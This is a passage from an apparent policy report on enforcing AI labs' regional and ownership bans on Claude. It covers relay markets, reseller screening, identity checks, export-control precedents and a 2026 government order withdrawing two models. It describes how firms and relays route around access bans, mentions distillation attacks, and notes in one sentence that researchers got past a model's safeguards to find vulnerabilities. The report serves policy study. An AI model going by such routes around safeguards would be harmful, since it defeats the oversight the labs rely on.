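|---|---|---|
| Shanghai has 60% of the holding company, which has 70% of the firm | 42%, under the limit | 70%, over the limit |
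| Shanghai has 40% of the holding company, which has 80% of the firm; Shanghai has the other 20% directly | 32% + 20% = 52%, over the limit | 20%, under the limit |

The US government has published guidance for its own 50% rule, but Anthropic did not specify in its announcement which method applies. The method that follows control fits the announcement better, because Anthropic's stated concern is what an authoritarian government can make a company do. A cautious reseller would still turn the firm away if either method gave more than 50%.

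The ban could also cover a firm that falls below the 50% ownership threshold, because Anthropic gives majority ownership as one example of control. A Shanghai investor might, for instance, hold 20% of a firm's shares but most of the votes. Someone also has to keep checking ownership, since a customer that passes the test in March may fail it in June after a takeover.

### Who checks the owners on a cloud platform

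The ban covers both direct customers and organisations that reach Claude through cloud services, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority-controlled by China, Russia, Iran, and North Korea*, which draws on the Financial Times. But the 2025 announcement doesn't specify who must check the ownership of these organisations.

A cloud provider can apply the location rule largely by software, because it knows the billing country and network address behind each request. It may also hold a customer's registration papers, but it has little commercial reason to trace the shareholders. The provider would normally welcome a Chinese-owned company in Singapore as a storage and computing customer. To apply Anthropic's rule, it would have to investigate that company and block a few models while continuing to sell the company everything else.

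Anthropic has a motive to check who owns its customers but often lacks the information. Even honest sign-up answers for Claude Platform on AWS would not reveal the Frankfurt firm's Shanghai owner. Resale makes this worse. The hypothetical integrator in Seoul is Korean-owned and filled in Anthropic's usage form for itself, so nothing on the form would change if a Shanghai company bought 60% of its client, the bank.

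The lab's simplest remedy is to ask every cloud customer to declare its ultimate owners, require resellers to collect the same declaration from their clients, and have all of these declarations renewed every year. Customers can lie, but a false declaration gives the lab a clear reason to close the account. The requirement would also catch companies that have never heard of the rule.

### The tightening of mid-2026

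Press reports in July 2026 suggest that large companies had found ways around the ban. The News International's *Anthropic closes loopholes allowing Chinese access to Claude AI* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that Chinese companies, including the payments group Ant, had used Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, "through workarounds". *Anthropic tightens controls as Chinese firms route around Claude restrictions* (Chang, 2026) also names ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and lists overseas entities and cloud services among the channels used. One of those services was Microsoft Azure, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Reportedly Moves Tightens Rules After Chinese Firms Bypass Claude Ban*.

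If the reports are right, Azure is a useful example because Anthropic itself operates Claude there. A lab that processes the prompts can check them for misuse, but a routine programming request from a Singapore subsidiary looks like one from any other software company.

Anthropic responded by expanding its detection systems and closing accounts. 新智元's *Anthropic拟全面封禁地下通道* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, adds that Anthropic promised to keep updating these systems with its partners. Anthropic also described itself as the only frontier AI company that explicitly bans sales to companies controlled from restricted regions, so by its own account no other frontier lab had followed in ten months. Azure could be allowed to sell OpenAI's models but not Claude to the same Chinese-owned subsidiary, so cloud providers can't screen buyers once for their whole catalogue.

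新智元 argues that these purchases break no country's law. It says that US controls focus on computing power, that a company calling a model through a subsidiary only breaches its contract, and that Anthropic can at most close the account. That is broadly right about ordinary access to most models. However, the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 (Masnick, 2026), which led Anthropic to shut off both. Chainalysis' *How Chinese AI Proxy Services Gain Access to U.S. Models* (2026) still goes too far in stating that the government bars Chinese users from tools like Claude and ChatGPT, because it is mostly the labs that bar them, through their terms.

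### Identity checks

Anthropic began introducing identity checks in April 2026. Users may have to show a government identity document and take a selfie. Unauthorised resale or access from an unsupported region can trigger a check, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* (2026). Anthropic says it uses verification for security and compliance, as Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026) reports.

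In October, Russian passport holders began to complain that Anthropic had closed their accounts right after a check. Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned* (2026) describes a Russian citizen living on a four-year visa in New Zealand, a supported country. Anthropic charged this user for a subscription and blocked the account two days later. Users in Georgia and Armenia told similar stories. One of them published a letter in which Anthropic's security team cited "a large number of signals" but did not name the rule the user had broken.

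Some people with Chinese passports passed the checks and kept their accounts, while one user passed on October 31 and lost access after a second check on November 12, as EconoTimes reports. All of this comes from people who chose to post online, who may not know or mention everything about their own accounts. Anthropic had not commented on the complaints when Meduza reported them, and by November 12 it had published no totals for checks or closures. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the checks wrongly exclude a handful of people or thousands.

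If Anthropic did close accounts because of a passport alone, it applied a stricter rule than the one it publishes. That would be policy drift in enforcement on the lab's own service, with no reseller involved. A passport is also weak evidence that the published rule excludes someone, because it shows citizenship but not where they are, who employs them or who owns the employer.

### How the relay market works

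Large companies rarely use relay services because they do not want to expose their code and business plans, according to 新智元. The customers are more often individual developers and smaller firms. Resellers operate quite openly. *Inside the Black Market for America’s Artificial Intelligence* (Feldman, Dagher and Xiao, Lawfare, 2026) describes resellers that advertise on GitHub, Taobao and Telegram, take payment in yuan through WeChat or Alipay, and forward requests through accounts registered abroad. About six of the roughly 30 tenants in one Beijing office building are in this business, according to an occupant quoted in The Information's *How China’s Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market*.

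*Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access* describes the supply chain behind the sellers: businesses that collect accounts in bulk, dealers in unused quotas, identity brokers and payment processors, with relay servers between them and the labs. Some of these businesses exploit people who hand over their biometric data. Free software for running a relay is also available. Markovic (2026) reports in *80,000 relay servers help users in China* that one popular program has 26 commercial sponsors. Fifteen of them sell access to models, two sell accounts, and most of the others sell network services.

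Relays often charge well below the lab's price. Willison (2026) attributes the discounts to abused free trials, stolen credit cards and other companies' poorly protected chatbots, so people who never agreed to pay bear part of the cost. A relay can also save money by substituting a cheaper model, as Zhang and colleagues found in their audit. A buyer offered Claude at half price should therefore assume that someone else is covering part of the cost or that the model is not Claude.

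Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, surveyed 100 of these services and found that 40% accepted cryptocurrency, mostly stablecoins, which track the value of an ordinary currency. Payments from wallets that Chainalysis suspects are linked to China rose above normal in the days after US labs launched new models. The rise is consistent with buyers rushing to try or copy the models, but Chainalysis acknowledges that its data cannot confirm the cause.

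### What the counts of relay servers measure

The security firm Team Cymru has produced the best-known figures, and Markovic gives two of them in the same article.

| Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|
| 10,867 (also given as "over 10,800") | Relay servers that Team Cymru confirmed in an eight-day window of scanning data |
| More than 80,000 | The later total, after Team Cymru had found more |

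The later figure is about seven times the earlier one, but the market may not have grown sevenfold, since a longer search finds more servers even if nobody sets up a new one. Neither figure is a count of businesses or users, because one seller may run many relays, and a few friends sharing a subscription could run the same software as a commercial seller.

Traffic data provide a little more evidence of use. Team Cymru examined a cluster of 304 relays in the United States and saw more than 4,000 addresses in China and Hong Kong connect to it, or about 13 per relay. Over eight days in late August, those addresses uploaded about 14 terabytes and downloaded more than 7. Only 17 relays sent traffic directly to Anthropic, uploading about 81 gigabytes and downloading about 1.4.

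That ratio of 58 to 1 could be consistent with large-scale automated querying. But coding tools also send long files and get short edits back, and a company collecting answers to train a model would presumably want more output. Team Cymru could not read the prompts or answers, so it could not tell whether anyone was distilling Claude.

The firm gave the relays' addresses to the AI companies. Blocking those addresses helps for a while, but the first 10,867 relays were spread over 457 networks. The largest hosting provider had no more than about 11% of them, so even if it removed all the relays it hosted, roughly nine in ten would still be running.

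### What a relay does to the lab's policies

Claude's trained refusals still apply when a relay forwards requests to the real Claude, and the lab's real-time classifiers still check each prompt. The lab mainly loses the ability to connect requests to a person, because one account may have dozens of users and one user's requests may arrive through several accounts. MITRE's *AI Service Proxies*, an entry in a catalogue of attack techniques, warns that these services mix traffic from different accounts and cloud platforms, which can make malicious activity hard to detect.

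The attacker with 93 flagged prompts a month looked like a busy security tester on each of three hosts. If those prompts went through a relay with 30 accounts, each account would have about three flags a month, far fewer than an ordinary honest tester would have. The hosts' monthly flag counts would be of little use, because the payment details behind each account would belong to the relay or its suppliers.

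Sanctions also fail to reach the person responsible. When the lab closes an account, the relay can replace it, and that person may never learn that the lab objected. The integrator in Seoul at least has a contract, a known address and something to lose, whereas a relay has no agreement with the lab that it intends to keep.

The relay operator may know who sent each request. According to Markovic, the latest version of the popular relay program lets operators set up individual user accounts, bill each user and audit their prompts. The records a lab would need may therefore exist, but they belong to an operator that profits from withholding them. The records also put users at risk, because a developer who pastes in an employer's source code is handing it to an unknown operator, and no data-processing agreement limits what the operator does with it.

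OpenAI has begun to regulate the difference between building a product on its models and reselling access to them. From November 20, 2026, third-party services that give users direct access to its models will need its approval, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Set Different Rules for AI Model Access* (2026). The rule is clearer than Anthropic's resale ban, and it will help most with businesses that want to stay on good terms with OpenAI. Relays that already hide from OpenAI will not apply, but approval will make honest services easier to identify.

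### Security against exclusion

The strongest security argument for regional bans concerns copying. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, argues that export controls on chips have left China with a large and growing shortage of computing power, and that Chinese developers are looking for ways around it. Distillation is attractive because training a model on the answers of another lab's model costs much less than developing the same abilities independently. In September 2026, the US agencies CISA, the NSA and the FBI warned that AI firms based in China were using distillation on a large scale.

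The bans have not stopped distillation. In June 2026, nine months after the ownership rule, Anthropic accused Alibaba of the "largest known distillation attack" on its models. Uren (2026), in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, is pessimistic about stopping it at all. A rule can still be worthwhile if it raises the cost of copying, but nobody has published an estimate of the increase.

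Klaassen (2026), in *The AI Model Distillation Paradox*, objects that Washington calls US labs' training on the world's writing fair use but Chinese labs' training on US outputs a malicious attack. This is a fair point about copying, and the labs have an obvious commercial interest in which copying is allowed. The objection does not address Anthropic's other argument, that a government could compel a company to use Claude for military or intelligence work.

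Regional bans mostly hurt people who threaten nobody. A programmer in Shanghai who wants help with a website cannot buy Claude legitimately. Some of these users will turn to Chinese models, and The Decoder lists several strong ones, including Qwen, DeepSeek and Kimi. Others will go to a relay, where they may get the wrong model and give their prompts to a stranger. Their payments also help fund the accounts and servers that distillers and attackers can hide among, so excluding harmless users makes dangerous ones harder to find.

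Opening sales to China would not end the relay market, however. Willison says people use relays to get cheap access, to get around regional bans, and in some cases to collect data for distillation. Opening sales would remove only the second reason, and relays that rely on stolen cards would still undercut the lab's prices. It would also mean giving up the ownership rule, which is the easiest part of the policy to defend because it targets organisations with the money and staff to copy a model. A lab could reasonably keep that rule and still be more generous to individuals outside the banned regions, for example by telling a Russian in New Zealand which rule the account broke and accepting proof of residence.

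Relay operators could also face legal action. Feldman and co-authors argue that the US government already has the tools to go after them. A contract claim is of little use against someone who opened an account under a false name, but prosecutors could pursue card theft without a new law on AI. They would still struggle to reach a seller in Beijing without China's help.

Advertising may be easier to stop. Some of these sellers advertise on GitHub. Microsoft, which owns GitHub and also offers Claude through Foundry, could remove the adverts without waiting for a court. It should be more careful with the software itself, because companies also use such programs legitimately to share out requests among accounts they have paid for.

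## What export controls show about selling through subsidiaries and distributors

A lab that bans buyers because of their location or owners is using contracts to impose the kind of rule that governments have long imposed by law on sales of weapons parts, chips and software. US export law is a useful comparison because officials publish detailed accounts of sales that violated it. The US government also applied that law to two of Anthropic's models for 18 days in June 2026.

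### Exports, re-exports and deemed exports

Two US agencies do most of the enforcement. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, controls exports of sensitive goods, software and technology. It keeps the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that may receive such items only under a licence. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) runs sanctions, which forbid most business with listed people and companies, as well as with some whole territories.

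US export rules can follow a product after its first sale. They can cover its export from the United States, its re-export from one foreign country to another, and its transfer to a new holder within the same foreign country. They also cover deemed exports, which Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains. If a company in California gives controlled technology or source code to a Korean engineer who works there on a visa, the law treats this as an export to Korea.

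In end-user screening, an exporter checks the names, addresses and owners of whoever will finally use the product against the government's lists. An exporter cannot escape liability by choosing not to look. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Order Relating to Cadence Design Systems*, knowing something includes being aware that it is highly probable, and officials may infer knowledge from "conscious disregard of known facts".

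### The 50% rule and its suspension

A listed company can easily get around a list of names if it can buy through a subsidiary with a different name. OFAC closes this gap by treating a company as blocked if sanctioned parties own 50% or more of it. BIS had no such rule for the Entity List until it published the Affiliates Rule in September 2025. That rule covered any entity at least 50% owned by listed parties, directly or indirectly, alone or together (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025), so two listed companies owning 25% each would have been enough.

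The wording also covers chains of ownership, which Anthropic's announcement of its own ownership rule left unclear. Under the Affiliates Rule, a company that is restricted because of its owners counts as a restricted owner itself. For example, the Shanghai company owns 60% of a Singapore holding company, which owns 70% of a software firm in Frankfurt. If the Shanghai company were on the Entity List, both the holding company and the Frankfurt firm would be restricted, even though the Shanghai company's indirect share of the Frankfurt firm is only 42%. The thresholds also differ slightly. A joint venture that is exactly half Chinese-owned falls below Anthropic's "more than 50%" threshold but would meet the US test if the Chinese owner were listed.

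The Affiliates Rule was in effect for six weeks, from September 29 to November 9, 2025 (Squire Patton Boggs, 2025). The government then suspended it for a year as part of a trade agreement with China, according to Fenwick's *BIS Suspends the Affiliates Rule, Lifting Restrictions on Restricted Party Affiliates* (2025). In November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) continued the suspension through January 10, 2027. While the rule is suspended, the restrictions apply only to listed organisations and parts of them that are not legally distinct, such as branches (Arnold & Porter, 2025). They do not apply to a separately incorporated subsidiary, even if a listed company owns all of it.

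A lab should therefore not rely on a clause that only requires resellers to obey US export law. Under such a clause, the ownership test would have begun to apply in September 2025, stopped applying in November and remained absent because of a trade negotiation. Anthropic's private rule did not change when the government's did, but it depends on ownership data that a reseller may have stopped collecting when the law no longer required it.

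### Microsoft's resellers in Russia

In April 2023 Microsoft agreed to pay about $3.3 million to settle two linked cases about sales to barred customers. OFAC (2023) counted 1,339 apparent violations between July 2012 and April 2019, involving sales and services worth $12.1 million. "Apparent" means the agency settled the matter without a court ruling. Of these violations, 1,252 involved sanctions related to Russia and Ukraine, and the rest involved sanctions related to Cuba, Iran and Syria.

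Many of the Russian sales went through independent companies called Licensing Solution Partners, and the work was divided as follows:

1. Microsoft Russia, a subsidiary, helped the partner find customers and negotiate bulk agreements with them.
2. The partner and the customer settled the final price and signed a supply contract.
3. Microsoft Ireland, another subsidiary, billed the partner once a year for the licences. The partner billed the customer.
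4. The customer downloaded the software and activated it with a product key, using servers in the United States and Ireland.

Microsoft therefore had a technical connection to customers it had no supply contract with, much as a host processes prompts from a reseller's clients. But a product key shows only that somebody has a licence. In some volume-licensing programmes, resellers did not give Microsoft complete or accurate information about the final customers, and Microsoft did not get it any other way.

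Some staff at Microsoft Russia deliberately made this worse. In 2014 OFAC sanctioned Stroygazmontazh, a Russian oil and gas construction company. When Microsoft's screening rejected a Stroygazmontazh subsidiary, employees in Russia arranged the orders under a pseudonym. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Microsoft To Pay Over $3.3m In Total Combined Civil Penalties* (2023) describes seven more sales, in 2016 and 2017, to two organisations on the Entity List. One was a federal institution involved with the bridge from Russia to Crimea, and employees ordered its licences in the names of parties that were not listed. The other was United Shipbuilding Corporation, which builds warships for the Russian navy. Its licences were added to the agreements of affiliates that were not on the list.

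Better screening would have caught many of the other sales. Microsoft often failed to recheck existing customers after the government added names to its lists. It also held names, addresses and tax numbers in separate databases and did not combine them. It missed companies owned by sanctioned parties and names in Cyrillic or Chinese script, although many customers had supplied their details in those scripts. A lab that screens the invented bank in Seoul only by the English name on a reseller's form could make the same mistake.

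OFAC found no evidence that managers or staff in Microsoft's US offices knew about the violations at the time. Microsoft discovered them in a review it had started itself, and reported them. The legal maximum was $404.6 million, but because Microsoft had reported the violations and OFAC judged the case non-egregious, OFAC started from half the value of the transactions, or about $6 million. It then reduced its penalty to $2.98 million because Microsoft had cooperated and taken corrective steps. The total penalty, including the BIS case, was about 27 cents per dollar of the sales involved.

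In response, Microsoft closed the accounts, deactivated the licence keys, and dismissed or disciplined the employees involved. It cut the number of resellers in Russia and vetted those that remained. Until Microsoft stopped new sales in Russia in March 2022, a central desk had to approve Russian service contracts after checking who the final customer was and who would benefit. Microsoft also made its screening continuous, with the help of investigators who could work in 16 foreign languages. Sales staff still had the first responsibility for compliance. A separate group tested their work every quarter and reported to senior management, and internal auditors checked both groups.

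### Cadence's customer with two names

Cadence, a Californian company, makes software and hardware for designing computer chips. In July 2025 it agreed to plead guilty to conspiring to break export controls, after its Chinese subsidiary supplied the National University of Defense Technology. The university answers to China's Central Military Commission. The US Bureau of Industry and Security had put it on the Entity List in February 2015 because it used American components in supercomputers that US officials linked to nuclear weapons research.

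Cadence's export control officer told staff about the listing the same day. The subsidiary went on selling to a customer called Central South CAD Center, or CSCC, which was the university under another name. Three months later, the head of sales in China e-mailed colleagues, warning them to write "CSCC" in English and to use the university's name only in Chinese characters because the subject was "too sensitive", according to the Justice Department's *Cadence Design Systems Agrees To Plead Guilty And Pay Over $140 Million*. Sales staff earned commissions for meeting quotas.

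People outside the sales team had seen clues. CSCC's address in the customer database did not exist, but it closely resembled one on the university's campus. Technicians installed equipment on that campus, and one described the site as a military base. In April 2020 a credit manager reported that there was "literally nothing" about CSCC in English and that a colleague had found nothing in Chinese. A finance executive suggested relying on CSCC's payment history. Cadence's subsidiary then exported another $15.6 million worth of products to CSCC.

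Cadence had also asked CSCC in January 2019 for a letter confirming that no prohibited user was involved. Sales stopped only in September 2020, after lawyers in the United States began more thorough checks because the regulations had changed. By then Cadence had made 56 unlawful sales and loans worth $45.3 million. Relying on customers' declarations of ownership is therefore risky.

Cadence closed the account but agreed to move the contracts to Phytium, a chip designer that one employee called "the same customer", and transferred software and designs to it until February 2021. Because of gaps in Cadence's systems, three other companies, including Huawei, could still download its software after BIS had listed them, though most of the downloads were unusable without licence keys that Cadence had withheld. A lab that bans a customer likewise has to close all of that customer's accounts on every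 cloud, and check whether a new customer with the same staff is really the old one.

Cadence did not report itself, and prosecutors gave it only partial credit for cooperating because it had not volunteered relevant messages or made certain employees in China available for interviews. The fine was 20% below the legal maximum, and the combined net payment was more than $140 million.

### The cases of 2026

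The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has since punished a larger breach. Applied Materials, another Californian company, makes machines for chip factories. In 2021 and 2022 it sent ion implanters to its Korean subsidiary for assembly and then on to a Chinese company on the Entity List. *Applied Materials to Pay $252 Million Penalty to BIS* (2026) reports that Applied Materials and its Korean subsidiary agreed to pay the maximum penalty, twice the value of the shipments. They no longer employ the compliance staff and senior executives responsible, so a compliance department can itself contribute to a breach.

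In smaller cases, goods reached Chinese companies by other routes. Crowell & Moring (2026) describe a $1.5 million fine for Exyte, a German company whose Shanghai affiliate caused the transfer of equipment to SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer. KPMG's *U.S. BIS reaches settlement with manufacturer for export control violations* (2026) describes a Californian brush maker, identified by Kharon as Coastal PVA Technology, that sold to two listed Chinese companies through independent distributors.

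| Company | How the product reached the barred buyer | Value | Penalty | Penalty per dollar of value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, 2023 | Resellers and subsidiaries, some orders under false names | $12.1 million | $3.3 million | $0.27 |
| Cadence, 2025 | Chinese subsidiary, customer under an alias | $45.3 million | Over $140 million | Over $3 |
| Exyte, January 2026 | Shanghai affiliate, transfer within China | $2.8 million | $1.5 million | $0.54 |
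| Applied Materials, February 2026 | Korean subsidiary, then re-export | $126 million | $252 million | $2.00 |
| Coastal PVA, April 2026 | Independent distributors | $0.4 million | $1.7 million, suspended | $4.25 if it falls due |

Microsoft and Exyte, which have the two lowest figures in the last column, both reported their own violations. According to Mondaq, self-disclosure helped reduce Exyte's penalty. These five cases can't show how much self-disclosure lowers a penalty, because the conduct differed so much. Cadence, for example, had admitted to a crime involving a military university. Still, a company's lawyers could reasonably conclude from these results that reporting violations early costs less.

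### The order to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 12, 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the Commerce Department ordered the company to get a licence before exporting, re-exporting or transferring either model. The letter, which News Times (2026) quotes, covered every destination and every "foreign person", including through deemed exports. "Foreign person" includes anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, so the order applied to such people working in the United States, including some at Anthropic.

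Officials had learned of a report by researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's own distributors, who had got past Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to find software vulnerabilities. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick feared that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia could use the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the vulnerabilities were minor and that other public models could find them too.

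The order's legal basis was doubtful. Mayer Brown notes in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) that BIS advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 had treated remote access to cloud software as not being an export. A bill then before Congress would have given BIS power over remote access, which suggests that BIS did not already have that power. Harvard Law Review adds that a user who sends a prompt never sees the model's weights or code. The government's best answer may be the risk of distillation, but the rules on deemed exports exclude even compiled software from which an engineer could, with enough time, reconstruct the source code. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on June 23.

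None of this helped Anthropic on the evening of June 12, when it had to comply immediately or risk criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later explained that the company shut off both models for everyone because it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". It could easily have blocked the bank in Seoul, but it would have struggled to block only the few foreign engineers at an American company with hundreds of citizens. A lab can often tell which company holds an account and roughly where a request comes from, but neither reveals the user's nationality.

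The recall reached the cloud platforms the same night. AWS said in a notice that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access "for all users in all regions" (reproduced in IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access*, 2026). GitHub, a third party, suspended Fable 5 throughout its Copilot coding assistant, which people use on phones, on the web and in several programming tools (GitHub, 2026). Older Claude models kept working on both services.

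Companies further down the chain were less certain. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised customers to look for internal tools and automated agents that might call the models indirectly, and to check whether any supplier was still routing requests to a suspended model. The host can stop answering such requests, but the customer may be the only one who knows which of its tools have stopped working or what they switched to.

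### How the models came back

The first exemption, on June 26, avoided the problem of nationality by naming organisations. According to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*, Lutnick allowed the entities listed in an annex, including their foreign employees, to use Mythos 5. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the list included more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. Mayer Brown notes that the exemption also covered Anthropic's own foreign staff. Fable 5 remained unavailable.

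Anthropic meanwhile trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless programming requests. On June 30 Commerce lifted the controls on both models. Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own services on July 1, and Anthropic promised to restore it on AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry "as quickly as possible". Amazon later confirmed its return to Bedrock. The model had been withdrawn from Anthropic's services and the cloud platforms at nearly the same time, but the platforms' customers waited longer to get it back.

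The episode is good evidence that a lab can recall a hosted model. Export officials have much less control over products that have already shipped. Microsoft could deactivate its licence keys, but Cadence struggled to recover even hardware it had only lent to CSCC, partly because a manager's first priority was keeping the customer happy.

AWS's removal of a model from every account is weaker evidence that a lab can enforce its own policy on one customer. AWS did not have to identify anybody, and a government order stood behind Anthropic's request. Suspending a single client of the integrator in Seoul would require someone to identify that client and, without such an order, would take more persuasion. A lab should also avoid rules that depend on facts nobody in the chain can check quickly. Employers usually know their staff's immigration status, so a list of approved organisations that vouch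 for their employees is far easier to apply than a check of each user's nationality when they use the model.

The law on remote access is still changing. In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced controls on the remote use of advanced chips through data centres in third countries. The controls target computing power, not access to a particular model, but a local partner that runs a lab's model on American chips abroad may have to comply with both them and the lab's policy.

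### What a lab can copy

Requiring resellers to disclose the final customer is the easiest remedy to copy. Besides the declaration of ownership, a lab could require the client's legal name in its original script, registration number and address before the reseller activates the client. Each client would need a separate account so the lab or host could suspend one without suspending the others. Resellers may worry that the lab will use the list to approach their clients directly. The lab could address this by giving the data only to its compliance staff or an outside screening company, and promising in the contract not to use it for sales.

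Microsoft's failure to rescreen existing customers suggests that the lab should recheck clients whenever it bans another company, not only at the yearly renewal.

Customers should be screened by people who do not earn money from the sale. In the Cadence case, the employees who knew most about CSCC stood to lose commissions, and compliance staff in the United States did not have the same information. A lab could let a reseller collect the documents but make the final decision itself. It should also give support engineers and billing staff a simple way to raise doubts, since technicians and credit managers at Cadence had noticed inconsistencies. Owning the seller offers little protection, since Microsoft and Cadence both owned the subsidiaries whose staff concealed the customers.

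Reseller contracts could also adopt the definition of knowledge used in export control law, so that a reseller would be in breach if it had good reason to suspect a client and chose not to ask. Without such a clause, a reseller that keeps poor records can more easily claim ignorance than one that investigates.

Credit for self-reporting is harder to reproduce, because it works best when silence is dangerous. Suppose the integrator in Seoul earns $200,000 a year from a client that it knows is breaking the lab's policy, and $2 million a year from all its Claude business. The lab promises not to punish a reseller that reports a client. Reporting therefore costs the integrator $200,000. If it keeps quiet and the lab finds out, it loses the whole $2 million. Looking only at one year's income, silence is cheaper unless the chance of discovery is above 10%:

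200,000 ÷ 2,000,000 = 10%

Now add a government fine of $20 million for a reseller caught hiding a violation. The integrator would do better to report if the chance of discovery were only about 0.9%:

200,000 ÷ 22,000,000 ≈ 0.9%

A lab cannot impose that fine, so it has to make discovery more likely through audits, test purchases and its own monitoring. It should still promise leniency to resellers that confess, because a reseller that expects to lose everything will not come forward. A fair policy would suspend the client's account, let the reseller's other clients keep their access, and terminate only resellers that concealed what they knew.

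### What a lab cannot copy

Investigators had years of internal e-mails, expense reports and meeting notes to show that Cadence's staff knew who CSCC was. A lab can't subpoena such records from a reseller. It can negotiate a right to audit, but a reseller with something to hide can refuse the audit and lose the contract. Even with the threat of prosecution, the Justice Department did not get full cooperation over employees in China, so a lab should expect less.

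A lab also can't deter individual employees with the threat of prosecution, which a salesperson risks by hiding a customer from BIS. A salesperson who hides a customer from Anthropic may risk a bonus or a job. If a reseller's client is on a sanctions list, the lab can point out that the reseller already faces legal penalties. But the Shanghai-owned firm in Frankfurt may not be on any government list, and then the lab can enforce its policy only through the contract.

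Governments also publish their lists, so one screening system can serve thousands of exporters. Labs keep the names of banned customers private, so a company that loses its Claude account through one reseller can try another the next day. A private list shared between Anthropic and its authorised resellers would help, if customers could find out why they were on it and appeal. Identity checks have already led Russian users to complain about unexplained closures, and a shared list with no appeal could cause similar problems.

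A lab can at least suspend an account without going to court. But it loses revenue when it cuts off a large reseller, whereas BIS earns nothing from exporters' sales.

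## Regional offices, local partners and government customers

Cutting off a national government can hurt a lab far more than cutting off a reseller. In a small country, the government may be the largest buyer of computing, and it writes the laws that bind the lab's local office. The employees who would have to report the government's misuse live under those laws, and some may have served in its army or ministries.

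### Pressures on local staff and partners

A country manager's sales targets cover one country, where a single customer can determine whether they are met. Alon Haimovich, who ran Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary until May 2026, joined the company as its public-sector lead. Microsoft's *Israel Subsidiary Leadership Changes* (2026) credits him with making Israel one of the three fastest-growing countries in its peer group. Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy* reports that Microsoft promoted him partly because it wanted more government business after losing Nimbus, the Israeli government's main cloud contract, to Amazon and Google.

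Local law can stop employees from telling headquarters what they know. Secret government projects often require a security clearance, and an employee who describes such a project to a manager abroad may be committing a crime, even if company policy requires employees to report misuse.

National loyalty can have the same effect without any law. Staff at Microsoft Russia disguised orders to get sales through, and employees who believe their country is fighting for its survival may have an even stronger reason to help a customer and say little about it.

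A local partner may be close to the government from the start. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan chairs G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company that works with OpenAI. He is also the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and the president's brother, according to Albergotti (2026), *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi’s G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version*. If the UAE government broke a lab's rules, G42's managers would have to report a government in which their chairman is a senior official.

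### Microsoft Israel and Unit 8200

The best-documented case of these pressures involves Microsoft and its customer Unit 8200, the Israeli military's signals intelligence unit. The case mainly concerns cloud storage rather than a frontier model, although Microsoft also switched off some AI services.

In November 2021 Unit 8200's commander, Yossi Sariel, met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, at the company's headquarters. +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*, part of a joint investigation with the Guardian and the Hebrew outlet Local Call, reports that the unit then got a separate area within Azure. Microsoft engineers, including some Unit 8200 veterans, worked with the unit daily. Leaked documents suggest that by July 2025 Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data, equivalent to about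 200 million hours of audio. It is not known how much of this data belonged to the unit.

Microsoft's first review ended in May 2025, after employees protested against the company's work for the Israeli military. The reviewers interviewed dozens of employees, read documents and found no evidence that the defence ministry had broken Microsoft's terms. Microsoft (2025) acknowledged that it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers, but the later reports were mainly about data on Microsoft's servers.

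On August 6 the Guardian and its partners reported that Unit 8200 was using Azure to store recordings of millions of phone calls by Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank. Three Israeli intelligence sources told the reporters that the military had used the recordings to plan airstrikes. Nine days later Microsoft announced a second review, led by the law firm Covington & Burling.

The new reviewers went through Microsoft's own financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages. They did not open the ministry's files, because Microsoft had promised its customers privacy. On September 25 the company's president, Brad Smith, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the review had found evidence for parts of the Guardian's story and that Microsoft had disabled certain storage and AI services. He also thanked the newspaper, whose outside sources "had information we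 could not access".

The suspension came 50 days after the Guardian's story. The Guardian later reported that the data had apparently left the country after the story was published, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation into Israel's military use* (2026). Intelligence sources said the unit planned to move the data to Amazon Web Services, according to a Guardian passage reproduced by BHRRC, a business and human rights group. Amazon and the Israeli military did not respond to the newspaper's questions. Microsoft enforced its rule on its own servers, but doing so probably did not end the surveillance.

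Globes reported that a team from abroad visited Microsoft's Israeli office in spring 2026 to examine its work with the defence ministry. Microsoft announced Haimovich's departure in May and published a final summary of the investigation in June. In August it named his successor, Nati Amsterdam, from the chip company Nvidia.

### What Microsoft has confirmed

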